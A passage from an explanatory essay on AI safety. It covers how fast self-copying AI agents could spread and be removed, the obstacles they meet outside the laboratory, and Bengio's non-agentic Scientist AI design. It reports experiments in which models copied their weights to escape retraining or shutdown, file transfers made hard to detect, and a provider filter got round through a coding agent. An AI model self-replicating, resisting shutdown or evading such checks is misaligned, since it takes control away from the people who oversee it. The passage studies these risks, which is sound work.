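| 6% (Qwen3.5-122B, third target) | 2 | 5 |

The figure of 170 million is unrealistic because suitable machines would run out long before copies reached that number. The other rows show that a low success rate slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Even at a 6% success rate, one copy would become about 70,000 within a week if there were enough suitable machines and nobody removed any copies.

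Removal changes the result more. Anthropic expects a replicator on household devices to double in a matter of days. If *T* is the time the population takes to double when left alone and *L* is the average time a copy survives before somebody removes it, then

daily growth rate = 0.693/*T* − 1/*L*

Here 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, and both times are in days. With a doubling time of two days, each copy produces about 0.35 new ones a day, or one every 2.9 days. If copies survive for less than 2.9 days on average, the population shrinks. With an average survival of two days, it halves every 4.5 days; with five days, it doubles every 4.7. In general, the population shrinks if defenders remove copies within about 1.44 doubling times on average. They don't have to find every copy at once, as long as they keep up that pace.

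The clean-up of Mirai, a network of hijacked household devices that spread in 2016, gives a rough idea of how fast self-copying agents could be removed. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that where internet providers isolated infected networks, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days. If the removal rate was steady, infections survived about 5.5 days on average. Removal at that rate would shrink any population that takes longer than about 92 hours (3.8 days) to double. If setting up were the only step that took time, the smaller model in Anthropic's study (28 to 51 hours) would spread faster than it was removed, and the larger one (71 to 150 hours) might. Finding and entering devices also takes time, which helps the defenders. But Mirai did not adapt, and a worm that did might be harder to remove.

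If copies spread as fast as in Palisade's demonstration, defenders would have to remove them within about 77 minutes on average to contain them. Companies take a median of ten days to notice an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report that Air and colleagues cite. Manual removal would be too slow, so only a shortage of suitable machines or an automatic defence would stop copies spreading that quickly.

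### Obstacles outside the laboratory

A shortage of machines is quite likely at present. Air and colleagues accept that few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. They think the main bottleneck is probably finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable, a step they did not test. But they note that models are shrinking and more companies are installing GPUs. Qwen3.6-27B already runs on one data-centre GPU that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, and it beat a model from the same family with more than four times as many parameters.

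Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, writes that the size of current models would make covert spread easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. The files for Qwen3.5-122B total about 119 gigabytes and would take 13 hours to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. Air and colleagues answer that such transfers are routine for companies that work with AI, and that their agents moved the files in several ways, so there was no single pattern to look for. Their answer is strengthened by the fact that these companies are also the ones with suitable GPUs. A hospital would notice a 119-gigabyte transfer sooner, but its computers probably couldn't run the model.

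A model that copies itself onto household devices does not need scarce GPUs, but the devices have very little computing power. Centrum.cz reports Anthropic's estimate for a network the size of Kimwolf, a recent network of hijacked devices. Its roughly two million devices could hold 133,000 copies of a model, but their combined computing power would equal at most 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A criminal could rent 40 such chips for between $100 and $160 an hour at the prices Palisade quotes. Unlike a rental account, hijacked devices cannot be cut off by a company cancelling the service, and they could also be used to flood websites with traffic, as such networks already do.

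The objection that the weaknesses were planted is harder to dismiss. Palisade's targets kept login details where real applications rarely leave them, and Anthropic removed the break-in altogether, so it calls its result an upper bound on success in the real world. Both reply that models are getting better at breaking into computers anyway. The agents that got into Hugging Face support this, since nobody had planted weaknesses there, but they were among OpenAI's most advanced models, and there were hundreds of them. Their success doesn't show that a nine-billion-parameter model on a television box could do the same, and no published experiment has combined a realistic break-in with a model small enough to run on such a device.

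Hintze points out that copies of a model would not evolve as they spread, because copying a file of weights is exact and evolution requires variation. He tested alternatives in which a model writes a program that trains its offspring, and tiny language models replicated and improved through selection. He considers this technically and economically infeasible for a large model for now. However, Anthropic's experiment with notes suggests a cheaper way for copies to improve. The weights stayed the same, but what one generation had learned helped the next, much as the notes in OpenAI's shared store helped later agents.

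### Whether agents would copy themselves unasked

In the Palisade and Anthropic experiments, researchers set replication as the task, so the results show whether models can copy themselves, not how likely they are to try unprompted. According to Air and colleagues, the AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even though measured ability rose from 5% to 60% over the period.

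Other researchers have seen models try to copy themselves, usually after giving them a strong reason to. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Pan and colleagues describe systems that discovered, while working on an unrelated task, that people intended to shut them down, and copied themselves first so that they could continue. Both cases show that a model can decide to copy itself through its own reasoning, but in both the researchers had set up a threat that the model could avoid by copying itself.

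A low propensity to self-copy protects people only from agents that act on their own initiative. Someone who wants a self-copying agent can download an open-weight model and tell it to copy itself, as Palisade did. The models' refusals were only a small obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first target, in none against the second and in 78% against the third. Further training can also remove refusals from an open-weight model entirely. Deliberate release by a person is therefore the more immediate danger, because it doesn't require a misaligned goal or weights stolen from a company.

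Closed models refuse unevenly too. Hintze used Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent to write all the self-replicating programs in his study. When he asked the same model directly for such a program, the provider's filter blocked the request.

### Replication in safety policies

Pan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all placed self-replication at the highest level of risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given it less weight, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, for a model that could replicate autonomously. The 2024 version turned this into a "checkpoint" that did not trigger the safeguards by itself, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI moved replication from the capabilities it tracks to those it only researches,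 so a model's ability to copy itself no longer delays a release.

The companies relaxed these rules while the measured ability was rising, which looks bad. A reasonable defence is that copying does little harm unless an agent can also break into machines or pay for them, so a developer could restrict those abilities instead. This defence is weaker for agents that already have legitimate access to many machines, as coding agents often do. It also depends on the developer controlling the weights, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies don't apply to someone who runs Qwen or GLM on a rented server.

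For those models, protection depends more on the owners and makers of the machines. Britain has banned default passwords on connected devices, which makes new hosts harder to find and so lengthens the doubling time. Internet providers that isolate infected networks shorten the time a copy survives. Anthropic's researchers recommend both kinds of measures, but they expect self-copying agents to adapt and advise preparing for a world in which the agents are "here to stay".

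## AI without goals of its own: the Scientist AI proposal

Shutdown instructions, monitors and sandboxes all try to limit what an agent does. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who helped develop the methods behind current AI, wants to build capable systems that are not agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to bring anything about. If agency is what makes capable systems dangerous, such a system could be just as knowledgeable as an agent and much safer.

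### Theories, probabilities and a fixed set of data

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories, written as statements about causes and effects, that could explain the data. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true. It averages over all the plausible theories instead of relying on the best one. Each theory's weight depends on how simple it is and how well it explains the data:

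weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

The averaging matters most when the system checks other agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Scientist AI predicts the consequences, and separate software compares the predicted risk with a safety limit. Suppose two theories explain the evidence equally well. The simpler theory gives the patch a 0.1% chance of destroying data, and the other gives it a 50% chance. If the other theory takes three more bits to state, it gets an eighth of the simpler one's weight, and the average risk is 5.6%. With a limit of 1%, the software blocks the patch, which it would have allowed if the system had used only the simpler theory.

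Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, so they may also imitate the aims of the people who wrote it. The Scientist AI would be trained on data that records each claim as something somebody wrote. The system would have to work out whether the claim is true or whether, for example, the writer was trying to sell something. It could then learn to predict what a liar would write without adopting the liar's aim of deceiving people.

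The training is also meant to give the system no stake in what happens. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for the results of its actions, whereas the Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, with one correct probability for each question. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call this consequence-invariant training. Training may not favour one version of the system over another because of what its answers cause after release. Developers may not even choose the version whose forecasts proved most accurate in use.

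### How much agency is left

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that an AI system is dangerous in the way they fear only if it combines intelligence, a range of possible actions and goal-directedness. Their design keeps the intelligence, restricts the actions and removes the goals. Measured against the four characteristics that Chan and colleagues use, it removes less:

| Characteristic | In a Scientist AI |
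|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Removed, if training works as intended |
| Directness of impact | Much reduced, since it only returns probabilities, but as an automatic check it can allow or block an action with no person in between |
| Long-term planning | Partly removed: it keeps no memory between questions but can still predict far ahead |
| Underspecification | Remains: the user asks a question without explaining how to find the answer |

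Even the first row depends on the definition of goal-directedness. Chan and colleagues' definition could still cover a Scientist AI, because accurate prediction is a measurable objective. Bengio and colleagues define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome in the world to another. Their definition is more useful here, because a system that is indifferent between outcomes has no reason to seek power over them.

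### Whether agents would replace it

The idea is older than LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to develop it. In about 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed what he called tool AI, using Google Maps as his example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. The program doesn't act to maximise anything, so tricking the driver would serve no goal.

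The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that users would abandon tools for agents, partly because people are slow. If human decisions take up half of a process's time, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the whole process. The faster the software becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person. The person may also stop being useful. In chess contests between mixed teams of humans and programs, human mistakes increasingly decided the games after about 2007.

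Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. A system learns more efficiently if it can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think. An agent can also always act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

That last argument applies only to the best possible agent. As Gwern acknowledges, it assumes enough data and a horizon long enough for exploration to be worthwhile. It also leaves out any harm the agent does while learning. Many of the choices on his list, such as which part of a text to focus on, happen inside the computer and don't require a preference about the outside world, so a Scientist AI could make them too. The 2026 design can spend longer on a hard question by proposing intermediate statements and estimating the probability of each. Bengio and colleagues also argue that probabilities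 are enough to design good experiments, which people could then carry out.

The argument about speed is harder to answer. In Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, Bengio calls it a "false choice" to say that we need agents to benefit from AI. He may be right about medical research, where a good hypothesis is valuable in itself, but his claim is less convincing for tasks such as moving a dentist's appointment, where the user wants the action and has little use for a forecast. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories still favour agents because of the prospect of quick profits.

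Bengio's answer to this competition is partly political. In the CBS News interview *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he calls on companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems. His technical answer is to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for the agents that companies build anyway. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that he said at LawZero's launch that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with every new generation of agents, using a method that none of the leading companies has adopted.

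Another objection is that developers can't keep a capable system tool-like even if they want to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this pattern, since their training had encouraged persistence. But a Scientist AI would not be rewarded for finishing tasks, so the objection applies to it only if good prediction also requires drive, which nobody has shown.

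### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecaster without goals can still affect the world, because people act on forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if a trusted AI publishes that figure. If the AI publishes 99% instead, customers withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are correct. The average squared error of a correct forecast *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. A developer who kept whichever version had the best record would therefore favour the one that makes the bank likely to fail. This is why the ban on choosing versions by their results in use matters. Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in their small game, where selection between learners restored an incentive that each learner's own training had left out.

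If each of two forecasts would come true if published, the ban does not settle which one the system should publish. Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest asking the system what would happen if it did not exist or could not affect the world. That stops it from steering events through its answer, but the answer may turn out wrong once people read it. For example, a forecast of a traffic jam can prevent the jam by leading enough drivers to take another route.

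In the 2026 design, the system predicts what would happen if each possible forecast were published. Separate code finds the forecasts that would come true and chooses between them using written rules that people can inspect, such as picking the one with the lowest chance of harm. In the bank example, the system would publish 5%. This is a better answer, although the published forecast still influences events. A rule now makes the choice instead of a neural network, but somebody has to write that rule, and Bengio and colleagues admit that they do not resolve the very difficult question of what counts as harm.

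### A question-answerer in a loop

A user could ask the Scientist AI what a capable agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The Scientist AI would then be making the decisions in an agent loop. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a planning tool might even recommend this arrangement, because the AI is one of the most powerful resources its owner has and the best plan may be to use it as an agent.

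Bengio and colleagues accept that users could do this, deliberately or by accident. In 2025 they proposed that another copy of the Scientist AI should check questions and answers for unacceptable risks, supported by security measures and laws. By 2026 the design itself included a loop, in which ordinary code pursues the task and the predictor vets the steps. People can read a goal written in code, which is an advantage over current agents, whose goals come from training and have to be inferred. But gaining resources helps achieve a written goal as much as a learned one, so safety still depends on the guardrail.

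The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of harm. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a set amount or more, compared with staying silent. Over a long task, small increases can add up. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and each of 100 steps adds 0.05. Every step passes, but the log-odds rise by 5, which takes the chance of harm from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues say that a real system would also need to limit the risk of the whole run. They leave the details to later work, along with the safety of agents built on the predictor and of several predictors interacting. Those are the cases most like the incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere.

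### Whether hidden goals could still appear

Training might also produce a predictor with a hidden goal by accident. The main theorem of the 2026 paper puts a limit on this:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

To find *R*, one groups untrained predictors by the size of their errors and takes the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply the dangerous share of any group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

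Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. In practice, one blind spot, such as a failure to recognise a certain kind of manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors, and the chance would then be closer to 1%. The theorem excludes harm from honest mistakes, so it might not cover this case, even though the users would still be harmed.

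The argument for a small *C* is that training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world, so training does not directly favour dangerous predictors. That is plausible, but the paper concedes that nobody can directly compute *C* or *R* in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors and show that an estimate of *R* is too low, but failing to find any would not prove the estimate right. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the danger as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions", and this claim depends heavily on those conditions.

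### What LawZero has built

LawZero started with $30 million and over a dozen researchers. It planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the largest scale. Its 2025 plan was to adapt an existing model into a guardrail in the short term and train a Scientist AI from scratch later. An adapted model could be ready sooner, but it would start with whatever habits it had learned from imitating people.

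In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the system. LawZero does not appear to have published tests of a complete Scientist AI by December 2026. Its July paper sets out what data preparation must achieve but gives no finished method. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried the statistical methods only on short theories in particular fields. One practical test suggested in the 2026 paper is to retrain an existing language model with the new data and objective, then compare its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models.

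*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that if a Scientist AI is feasible, so is an "Engineer AI" that would design systems and prove them safe. Ordinary software could check the proofs, since checking a proof is easier than finding one. That would reduce the need to trust a neural network, but a valid proof can still rest on a wrong model of the world, so the main difficulty for both proposals is getting that model right.

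### Keeping agents but shortening the horizon

A milder option is to keep agents but reward them only for near-term results. In the hub example, a short enough horizon could make being switched off the best option under most goals. Bengio and colleagues also listed a short planning horizon in 2025 as one way to limit agents.

In simulations by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, a recommender that looked only one step ahead served users' original tastes better than a long-horizon one, but got 24% less engagement. Selection can undo the protection a short horizon gives, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' game. This could happen if a company rewards its agents for each hour's work but keeps the versions that earn most over three months. Both results come from simple simulations, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work for agents built on language models.

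Short-term rewards also make long tasks harder to learn, because many useful steps, such as checking a calendar before moving an appointment, only help later. A developer could ask a person or another model to score each step by how promising it looks. The agent would then learn to make preparations that the judge understands, but it would get no reward for a step whose benefit the judge can't foresee. But the reward would again be a form of approval, and the GPT-4o update showed how that can go wrong.

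A short horizon also does not prevent harm that is rewarded immediately, such as copying a forbidden answer, or remove long-range goals that a model has learned from human text. The agent that Shah and colleagues trained on 25-step games kept collecting useless shields in longer ones, so an agent rewarded over short periods may still behave badly when it runs for days. Developers can, however, try rewarding their existing agents over shorter periods and measure how much performance they lose.
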